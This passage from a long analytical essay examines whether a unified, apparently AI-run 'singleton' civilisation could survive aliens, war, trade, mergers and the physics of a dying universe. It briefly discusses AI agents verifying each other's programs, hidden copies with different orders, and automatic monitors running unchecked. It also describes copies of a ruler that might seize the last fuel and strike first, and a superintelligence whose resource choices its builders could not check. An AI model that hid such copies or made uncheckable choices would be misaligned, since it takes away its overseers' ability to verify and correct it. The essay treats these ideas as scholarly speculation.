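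*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) keeps the hard steps but adds the long delays that followed some of them. For example, oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. With such delays included, the model suggests only two or three hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future for life on Earth would also imply fewer steps, though a single step could still be unlikely enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

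In the grabby aliens model, fewer steps would mean that aliens appear over a longer period, so a meeting would probably come later. Humans would also look less early, which weakens the reason for believing in the deadline. But even with two steps, Hanson and colleagues still place humanity among roughly the first 12 percent of advanced life if some planets stay habitable for 20 billion years. How early humans look therefore depends heavily on which stars can host observers. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, probably do not host observers like us.

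Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does without hard steps altogether. In his model, each galaxy has a constant chance *λ* per year of launching something that spreads and stops observers from arising, such as self-copying probes. The fraction of the universe that it has filled by now is

f = 1 − exp(−kλ),

where *k* depends on how fast it spreads and when the first launch could happen. At a tenth of the speed of light, with launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full if one galaxy in a million had ever made a launch. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. A tenfold increase in *λ* takes the universe from half full to 99.9 percent full. So either such launches are extraordinarily rare, or we live in one of the gaps. Kipping does not forecast when a gap would close, because the model leaves out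 the ageing of stars.

The empty sky may also be poor evidence. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without producing much that astronomers would notice. That would undermine the grabby model's estimate of expansion speed but hardly change its estimate of how long it takes neighbours to meet. In the model, halving the speed also halves the distance between neighbours, so they meet at about the same time.

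There may also be nobody to meet. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply a series of factors, such as the share of planets where life begins, using a single best guess for each. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show that this can greatly understate the chance of an empty galaxy. In their example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint for each gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100, and the chance that it contains none is below 1 in 10^43. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives a 21 percent chance that the galaxy is empty.

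"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given realistic uncertainties, especially about how easily life begins. The lack of any sign of aliens raises this to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on how much weight one gives different kinds of evidence. But these figures cover only civilisations that exist now. Others could arise later, unless the singleton had already occupied the places where they would have begun.

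The rest of the disagreement is about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist, while the self-sampling assumption favours theories on which we are typical observers. A 2022 replication of the grabby aliens model, which started from uncertainties similar to those of Sandberg and colleagues, found that the answer depends mostly on which assumption is used. There will almost certainly be many grabby civilisations in the region that Earth could ever affect under self-indication, but there is about an 85 percent chance of none under self-sampling, contrary to what Hanson and colleagues concluded from the same assumption. The self-sampling result would reverse if planets around long-lived stars were definitely habitable.

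Kipping finds that a simple version of self-indication favours a universe about 63 percent full. Too few launches would mean civilisations rarely arise, and too many would leave no room for observers like us.

Philosophers have not agreed on either assumption, so a singleton's planners would have to allow for both answers. If they considered the first scenario in the table and the absence of aliens equally likely, they would put the chance of meeting aliens at 0.5 percent within 19 million years, 12.5 percent within 490 million and 37.5 percent within 2.2 billion. Aliens are therefore a minor threat to a singleton that aims to last a million years but a serious one if it aims to last a billion. The danger keeps growing until cosmic expansion has isolated each group of galaxies.

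### Why would two singletons fight?

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting.

Take two equally strong singletons that dispute 100 galaxies. War would ruin 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the other 80, so each expects 40 from fighting. An even split gives each of them 50. In general, if *V* is the total at stake, *D* the amount that war destroys and *p* one side's chance of winning, that side prefers any share *x* to war as long as

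p(V − D) < x,

and its opponent prefers the deal as long as

x < p(V − D) + D.

Here *x* can be anything from 40 to 60. The width of the range of acceptable deals equals the amount that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree: they may hide what they know, be unable to trust each other's promises, or be fighting over something they can't divide.

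Hidden information matters because each side gains by seeming stronger than it is. If both singletons believed they had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect 56 galaxies from war. Those expectations add up to 112, so no split of the 100 galaxies could satisfy both. Superintelligent parties could greatly reduce this problem, perhaps by pooling their evidence and simulating the war together, and at technological maturity neither could have a secret invention. But a fleet might be hiding anywhere in a million galaxies, and a singleton that revealed its weak points to prove its honesty would help its opponent attack them.

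A peace deal can fail even when both sides have full information. Suppose they are equally strong today, but one is growing and will later have an 80 percent chance of winning a war. The other could then expect only 16 galaxies from fighting and would have to accept almost any deal that gave it more. If the growing side can't bind itself to keep today's even split, the other does better to attack now, while it can still expect 40. A first-strike advantage has the same effect. If whoever struck first had an 80 percent chance of winning, each side would expect 64 galaxies from striking first, and neither could safely wait.

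Superintelligence would solve this only if each side could verify what the other would do. An AI can show the other side its program, while a human government has no comparable way to show its intentions. The other side would still have to check that this program controlled the fleets and that there was no hidden copy with different orders. Inspectors could check one star system thoroughly, but a territory hundreds of millions of light years across would change long before they had finished.

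The easiest cause of war to remove is a prize that the parties can't divide. If each singleton needed all 100 galaxies for one project, half would be useless to both. They could let a random event that both can observe decide who gets everything. Each would expect 50 galaxies from the draw, compared with 40 from war. But even this solution depends on the loser keeping its promise to hand over the galaxies.

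### Borders, conquest and destruction

Two singletons would need very little trust to keep a fixed border if territory is easier to defend than to conquer, since neither would gain by invading. Hanson and colleagues assume in some of their calculations that grabby civilisations stop expanding where they meet, though they accept that real ones might fight.

The first contact would probably be between frontier colonies too far from either centre to wait for instructions, so each colony would have to decide for itself whether to shoot or negotiate. Even a peaceful border would bring back pressures that the singleton had escaped. The singleton would need to keep up with its neighbour's defences, and its rebels would have somewhere to flee and someone to ask for weapons.

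Conquest requires either that attacking take few resources or that one side be much stronger. A difference in total size might matter less than it appears, because an old civilisation with ten times as many galaxies would need hundreds of millions of years to bring most of their resources to the fight. Two mature powers might therefore be about equally strong wherever their frontiers met. A singleton that had stayed small to keep its colonies loyal would not have this protection. Even then, both sides could avoid a war if the conqueror could prove that it would respect some of the loser's goals, because the loser might then surrender. Without that proof, the loser might have every reason to destroy what it was about to lose.

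Destruction is likely when a first strike can kill and the victim can't strike back. *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox* (2021) describes the "dark forest" idea, which it credits to Yu (2015). In this idea, civilisations compete for limited resources, and each behaves like a hunter that kills any other that reveals itself. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) suggests that natural selection on a cosmic scale may eliminate species that advertise their presence, and that intelligent species might reasonably keep quiet in case it does.

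A singleton would be better at keeping quiet than a divided world, where one reckless group could send a signal. But hiding may already be impossible, because Earth's air has contained a noticeable amount of oxygen for over two billion years, and a distant astronomer could take that as a sign of life. Hiding would also rule out large-scale expansion, which is the better protection against a first strike, since no ordinary weapon could hit a million galaxies at once. Vacuum decay might be an exception. Hanson and colleagues mention that a civilisation could trigger it soon after arising, and its neighbours would get no warning.

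### Trade and merger

Trade becomes attractive when seizing goods would take more resources than trading for them. The partners must also be able to check that they receive what they were promised, or exchange small amounts at a time so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Shipping matter between galaxies would take a lot of resources, so they would mostly trade information and favours. For example, one might agree to stop creating minds that suffer if the other preserved some planets with native life.

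Importing information would be risky for a singleton that guarded its goals. Its AI systems would have to read an alien text to judge its value, and the text might contain an argument that changed what they wanted. A singleton that had banned philosophy at home would be unlikely to accept it from outside.

A merger would go further. The two singletons would build a new agent together, inspect every part of it and gradually hand over their fleets and factories. If *A* and *B* measure how well an outcome meets each side's goals, the new agent might pursue

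W = ½A + ½B.

Suppose the 100 disputed galaxies each contain one unit of stars and one of gas. The first singleton values a unit of stars at 0.9 and a unit of gas at 0.1, and the second values them the other way round. If a border divides the galaxies equally, each side controls 50 galaxies, which it values at 50 in total. A merged agent would use all the stars for the first side's goals and all the gas for the second's, so each side would get 90. Trade could in principle achieve the same result, but half the stars and half the gas would have to be moved across the border, while a merged agent could use everything where it already was.

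Both sides gain and neither has lost a war, but the new agent's goals differ from the first singleton's. If the new agent came to a galaxy that could yield 10 units of *A* or 12 of *B*, it would choose *B*, while the first singleton would have chosen *A*. Whether the first singleton's goals have survived depends on what counts as survival. The first singleton approved the change in advance, so this isn't value drift, but no agent now pursues only the original goals.

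The blend of goals might not stay fixed either. In 2017, Andrew Critch showed that if two parties hold different beliefs when they design a shared agent, the most efficient design gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs predict events better. Both can agree to this because each expects to be right. Further mergers would also dilute the original goals. After nine mergers with powers that each brought as many resources as the first singleton started with, its goals would have a tenth of the weight in a combined order with ten times the resources.

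A merger needs the most verification of any outcome. Each side must be sure that the new agent has no hidden loyalty and that the other side has held nothing back. Each also needs some security during the handover, since the side that disarmed first would be vulnerable if attacking took few resources. A party might change its goals before the talks to get a better bargain, for instance by coming to care intensely about the whole territory. This would not help if others could detect the change and refused to reward it.

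These outcomes would leave very different things of the original singleton:

| Outcome | Ruling agency | Goals | Unity | Physical existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed border | Stays in charge at home | Unchanged | Holds at home, with a rival next door | Continues, with less room to grow |
| Defeat by conquest | Loses power | Survive only in the terms of surrender | Gives way to the conqueror's rule | Machines may survive under a new owner |
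| Destruction | Ends | End | Ends | Ends |
| Trade | Stays in charge at home | Unchanged unless imported ideas alter them | Holds at home, with a rival next door | Continues |
| Merger | Hands over to a joint successor | Become part of a blend | Extends over both territories | Continues |

The singleton could keep all four features if it won a war of conquest, although it would then have to govern its former enemies. Only conquest and merger leave one supreme authority over both territories. If the two powers instead keep a border between them or trade, each still rules its own territory but can no longer prevent every threat to its supremacy.

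### Influence without contact

Aliens too distant ever to meet might still affect what a singleton does. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld developed in 2017, applies the reasoning of superrational copies to strangers. For example, two civilisations that can never exchange a signal might each have a spare galaxy that would produce 1 unit of value by its owner's goals or 3 by the other's. If they reason so similarly that they will make the same choice, they get 1 unit each if both use their galaxies for their own goals, and 3 each if both use them for the other's. Each therefore has a reason to build what the other wants.

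The balance of attack and defence doesn't affect this kind of cooperation. Neither side can verify what the other does, so each has to predict the other from first principles. The dispute over superrationality applies here too. Even if the reasoning is sound, an alien mind might reason too differently for the singleton's choice to be much evidence about the alien's, and a singleton that guessed wrongly about what distant minds value would waste a galaxy's resources on something nobody wanted.

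Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scales. The host might consist of advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god, and it might have norms for newcomers. Bostrom argues that we may have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and that insisting on human values at any cost could be arrogant and unwise.

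One objection is that nobody knows whether a host exists or what it wants. Its members might disagree, and if there is no host, a singleton that gave up resources to please it would get nothing in return. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the host's norms, but its conclusions would still be hard for anyone else to check. If people built a singleton to serve them and it set aside part of their galaxy for the host, they might have no way to tell whether this was prudent or a mistake.

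Either kind of influence could leave the ruler, its final goals, its unity and its machines in place. But if a host can switch off the simulation or send a fleet, the singleton is supreme only as long as the host allows it.

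## How long can the universe sustain it?

Even a singleton with no enemies would have to survive the loss of its planet, then its star, and eventually every star. The earliest physical dangers come from the Earth and the Sun.

### Disasters on Earth

Geologists estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once every 17,000 years, though the interval could be from 5,000 to 48,000 years. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once every 100 million years. A singleton that lasted a billion years would go through about 60,000 such eruptions and ten such impacts.

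Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive the years of darkness that follow. Forethought adds that biological pandemics, another of the largest natural risks to people, would not affect an AI civilisation's machines. It also says that future technology would probably make asteroids easy to find and deflect. An object hundreds of kilometres wide could melt the Earth's surface and every backup on it, but nothing that large has hit the Earth for more than three billion years.

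Solar storms are worse for machines than for people. Tree rings record several in the past 15,000 years that were far stronger than any since the invention of electronics. A singleton would need spare transformers and shielded computers.

A singleton built to serve people would also have to keep them alive. It could survive a ten-year winter undamaged while they all starved, unless it had stored food for them as well as power for itself.

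The Sun grows about 10 percent brighter every billion years, and Forethought estimates that plants, animals and other complex life have 1 to 2 billion years left. Machines can tolerate more heat, and a singleton could also put a shade between the Earth and the Sun. A shade that blocked 9 percent of the sunlight would cancel a billion years of brightening. But in 7 to 8 billion years the Sun will swell and probably swallow the Earth, so the singleton would have to be somewhere else by then.

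The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is a red dwarf that should shine for about four trillion years. If dark energy behaves as the standard theory predicts, a singleton could last a trillion years on that star's light alone.

### From the last stars to the last black holes

The later limits matter only to a singleton that wants to last much longer than a trillion years, or to use as much of the universe's energy as it can.

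| Event | Years from now | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Star formation ends | 10^10 to 10^14 | How much gas galaxies recycle |
| The last stars burn out | 10^13 to 10^15 | When the last ones form |
| Galaxies lose most of their stars | About 10^19 | The estimate is rough |
| Protons decay | At least 10^34, perhaps never | Nobody has seen one decay |
| Black holes evaporate | 10^67 for one as heavy as the Sun, up to 10^100 for the largest | Nobody has observed the process |

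Star formation is already slowing. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, expect it to end within about 10 billion years, but it could continue far longer if galaxies keep reusing the gas that old stars shed. Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin estimate in *A Dying Universe* (1997) that ordinary stars will stop evolving by about 10^15 years from now. Close encounters between stars will gradually throw most of them out of their galaxies, and the rest will fall into the central black holes.

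Proton decay is the most uncertain event in the table. Many theories that try to unify the forces of physics predict it, but experiments using huge tanks of water have never detected it. The limit of 10^34 years applies to the kinds of decay that are easiest to detect. For decay into particles that detectors miss, the limit is only about 10^29 years. Either kind of decay would slowly destroy the machines and archives of a singleton made of atoms, along with the materials for repairing them. The singleton could still draw energy from black holes, but would have very little left to build with.

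A singleton could keep running after the stars burn out. Sandberg and his co-authors calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into radiation during its life. If a singleton took apart one star like the Sun and fused its hydrogen to produce about 20 trillion watts, the rate at which humanity uses energy today, the fuel would last around 10^24 years. That is at least a billion times as long as the last stars will shine.

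### The energy needed to erase a bit

A mind made of software uses energy to compute, and physics sets a minimum for one part of that work. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The memory becomes more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics something else has to become at least as much more disorderly.

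Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps deep space at about 3 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. As the universe expands, the radiation cools and this minimum falls. But if the expansion keeps accelerating, the temperature has a floor, because the horizon beyond which nothing can reach us also gives off very faint radiation. Sandberg and his co-authors put the floor at 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvin and expect the universe to reach it in about 1.4 trillion years. The minimum energy to erase a bit would then be 2.6 × 10^−53 joules, about 10^30 times less than today.

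On those figures, the energy in the Earth's mass could erase about 100 times as many bits after the wait as all the energy in the observable universe could erase today.

### Could a mind think for ever?

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a finite amount of energy might be enough for an infinite amount of thought. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, supposed that a copy of a mind could run at any temperature, with everything in it slowed down in proportion. At half the temperature, the mind would think half as fast and each thought would take half the energy, so it would use a quarter of the power. Over time,

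thoughts ∝ ∫ T dt and energy ∝ ∫ T² dt.

If the mind lets its temperature fall in proportion to 1/*t*, the first integral grows without limit while the second stays finite.

The mind must also get rid of its heat. The most heat that a body can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, while the heat the mind produces falls only as the square, so below some temperature the mind would start to warm up again. Dyson's answer was for the mind to hibernate, sleeping while its radiators shed the excess heat and spending a smaller and smaller share of its time awake. If that share falls in proportion to *T*, the powers in the two integrals become *T*² and *T*³. If the temperature then falls as *t*^−0.4, the mind's total number of thoughts grows about tenfold every time its age increases 100,000-fold, but its total energy use never passes a fixed limit.

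Dyson wrote this two decades before astronomers discovered that cosmic expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that his scheme fails in an accelerating universe. Once the universe reaches its lowest temperature, the energy needed per thought stops falling, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite number of thoughts.

They argue that the scheme would fail even without acceleration. In any universe that expands for ever, matter and radiation thin out faster than machines can gather them, so no civilisation can collect an infinite amount of energy. A hibernating mind also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to mend it. Their most general argument is that a mind made of finitely many particles has to erase old data to make room for new thoughts, and each erasure leaves the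 system in a lower energy state. A finite system has a limited number of these states, so it cannot keep having new thoughts for ever.

Krauss and Starkman accept that a mind might keep rearranging the same data for ever, but they would not call that life. A singleton whose only goal was to keep existing couldn't last this way either, because it would still have to erase errors from its records. But Krauss and Starkman estimate that physics allows a civilisation at least 10^50 to 10^100 years, though they expect dying stars and perhaps unstable matter to cause trouble sooner.

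### Would it gain by waiting?

If the same amount of energy allows more computation in a colder universe, a singleton might do best to collect as much energy as it could and then do almost nothing for a trillion years. Sandberg and his co-authors call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer, and propose it as a reason we see no aliens. The civilisations they describe are singletons in Bostrom's sense, or close to it, because the whole civilisation has to keep to the plan.

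The full gain of 10^30 is out of reach in practice, because a working civilisation heats itself. The paper's example is a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies 330 million light years across and uses up its ordinary matter within 10^33 years, before protons decay. It would have to give off 5.7 × 10^21 watts of heat, which would keep it at about 8 millionths of a kelvin. Erasing a bit would then take about 400,000 times less energy than it does today. To stay at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, the civilisation would have to spread the same work over about 6 × 10^44 years, and its atoms might not last that long.

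Waiting is also dangerous. Even if the gain were 10^30, a wait of 1.4 trillion years would be worthwhile only if the singleton's yearly risk of failure were below about 1 in 20 billion. At a yearly risk of one in a billion, its chance of surviving the wait would be about 1 in 10^608. Shorter waits have the same threshold, because the gain grows exponentially with time while the chance of survival shrinks exponentially.

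In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raise a deeper objection that depends on reversible computing. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has erased information and must release heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, then runs backwards until its memory is as it was at the start. In principle, if it runs slowly enough, only writing the answer and correcting errors must use up energy.

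Correcting errors in stored data can take very little energy. Finnveden's archive used 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data. If everything else about it ran reversibly, correcting its errors at 3 kelvin for a billion years would take about a thousandth of a joule, enough to lift a paper clip ten centimetres. Real machines would use vastly more, but storing the founders' goals would probably never take a large share of a singleton's energy.

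Both sides agree that a computer has to erase its errors and that the disorder has to go somewhere. Sandberg and his co-authors assume that it goes into the cosmic background. Bennett and colleagues point out that it could go into anything that is not yet as disorderly as it could be. Take a hot block of metal and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases bits and pushes their disorder into the cold block, until the two are equally warm. The number of bits it can erase is

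N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where *S* is the blocks' entropy, or disorder, at the start and *S*_max is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the background does not appear in the formula. The blocks can therefore erase as many bits today as in a trillion years, and today's universe is full of hot and cold things.

Waiting would help only after the singleton had used up all these differences. If it then had a store of matter at 300 kelvin, it could use the temperature difference to erase about 106 times as many bits with the background at 0.03 kelvin as with the background at 3 kelvin. But even then, the singleton could build a large insulated box, trap some of the background radiation in it and use that as another cold block. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter for boxes.

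So a singleton gains little by waiting until it controls, and has fully exploited, all the matter within its reach. Before then, it has little reason to delay. The argument seems right for today's universe, though Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out much of what an expanding universe does to radiation. The argument also gives a singleton a reason to expand, since even cold, inert rock would be useful for building boxes.

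### Is dark energy weakening?

The temperature floor exists only if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping tens of millions of galaxies, have put this in doubt.

Sound waves in the early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be about 490 million light years apart than they would be by chance. DESI measures how large that separation looks at different distances, which lets astronomers work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times over the past 11 billion years (Space Daily, *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars*, 2026).

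Physicists express the strength of such evidence in sigmas. A 3-sigma result turns up by chance about once in 370 tries, and they usually want 5 sigma, about one in 1.7 million, before calling something a discovery. In March 2025, DESI's data combined with the radiation left over from the Big Bang favoured dark energy that changes over time at 3.1 sigma. Adding data on exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which star catalogue the team used, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026).

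The evidence has since weakened somewhat. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a more precise measurement of the distant universe and got 2.7 sigma without data from exploding stars and 3.2 sigma with it. The figure without that data was 2.6 sigma in DESI's first data release, as *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) notes, so it has gone up and come back down. A real effect would usually become clearer as the data improved.

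Other surveys still point towards a problem with the standard theory. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars suggests that dark energy is changing (Lea 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*), and the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the theory (Quanta Magazine 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). Experts remain divided. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is very convinced by DESI's result. The cosmologist George Efstathiou replies that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

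The evidence for the acceleration itself is stronger. In *Model-independent and reconstruction-free evidence for cosmic acceleration from DESI baryon acoustic oscillations*, Herold, Addison and Riess (2026) found signs of it at 2.4 to 4.1 sigma using DESI's data alone. They assumed that space is flat, but did not assume any theory of gravity or of what the universe contains.

What happens next depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. If *w* is exactly −1, the density never changes. If *w* is −0.9, the density falls by about 19 percent each time the universe doubles in size. If *w* is −1.1, it rises by about 23 percent.

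If dark energy faded slowly towards zero, the lowest possible temperature would keep falling. That would remove one objection to Dyson's scheme, but a singleton would still have finite energy and memory, and the alarm clocks it needs to wake from hibernation would still break.

If dark energy became negative, the universe would stop expanding and collapse in a "Big Crunch". Starlight would grow hotter as the stars rushed closer, until the sky was hotter than the inside of a star and the stars broke up, as Prospect's *The science of eternity* describes. In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the data and got a crunch in about 20 billion years. In that case, a singleton could last ten billion years but not a trillion.

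Strengthening dark energy would lead to the Big Rip. If *w* stayed constant below −1, it would come in roughly

t ≈ 11 billion years / |1 + w|,

which is 110 billion years for *w* = −1.1 and over a trillion for *w* = −1.01. A singleton would have to use its energy before then. It could not prevent the rip, because any change it made to dark energy could spread no faster than light, and Sandberg and his co-authors think that even a small change might release enough energy to destroy it.

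DESI's data cover 11 billion years, so a forecast for the next trillion years extrapolates over a period about 90 times as long. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that physicists have a confusing number of incompatible models of dark energy, and that life eventually dies out in most of them.

### Could empty space decay by itself?

Vacuum decay might also start without a machine triggering it. In 2018 Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated that, if the known particles are the only ones, the present vacuum should last about 10^139 years. This estimate is extremely sensitive to the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, but they were 95 percent confident that the lifetime is more than 10^58 years. If so, other dangers would be far more pressing. Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum completely stable or much less stable.

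Observation gives a far weaker guarantee. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years does not show that cosmic disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if one had happened. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters that wipe out whole regions of space were common, few places would stay undisturbed for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters strike any given place less than once in a billion years on average.

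Their bound covers external causes, including ones nobody has thought of. But a singleton facing a risk at the bound would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a billion years and practically none of lasting a trillion. Confidence that it would last longer has to come from theories of physics.

### Would scarcity break it up first?

When a singleton runs short of energy depends mainly on its goals. One that only wanted to maintain a modest order would have enough for 10^24 years or more. If it wanted as much of something as possible, it would be short from the beginning, because it could have used the energy that stars radiate into empty space. If all its parts share the same goals, they only have to work out how best to divide the last of the energy.

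Disunity would make any shortage much worse. Bennett and colleagues note that even a reversible computer loses some energy to a kind of friction, and that the loss per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A computer running ten times as fast therefore uses 100 times the power, and one running 1,000 times slower makes its fuel last a million times as long. A united singleton could think as slowly as it liked, but two hostile provinces would each have to match the other's speed to avoid being outwitted, and both would use up their fuel sooner.

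A plan to save energy for later would also tempt parts of the civilisation to steal it. If the stored energy grew more valuable every year, a province that stole all of it just before the end of the wait would gain far more than one that stole it at the start. Sandberg and his co-authors suggest leaving automatic monitors running to stop any part of the civilisation from using the energy early. The monitors would have to keep enforcing the wait until it ended, with nobody awake to check on them.

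Cosmic expansion would at least limit the size of any war, since each group of galaxies would be out of reach of the others long before its stars burned out.

A singleton that served biological people would find it harder to budget energy. Krauss and Starkman put a person's energy use at about 200 watts, and a human body needs roughly that much however cold the universe gets. Eight billion people would therefore use 1.6 trillion watts. Software minds could live on far less by slowing down, so the singleton might have to choose between keeping its remaining people alive and supporting many more software lives later.

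The danger would be greatest for a ruler whose copies each wanted to survive, like the two copies sharing a battery. Such copies might cooperate for a very long time because each expected to need the others again, but that reason would disappear as the last fuel ran down. A copy that did not expect to survive another year would have nothing to lose by seizing the remaining fuel, and the others, expecting this, would have a reason to strike first. Copies that wanted the same outcome for the world would not have this problem, even in the final year.
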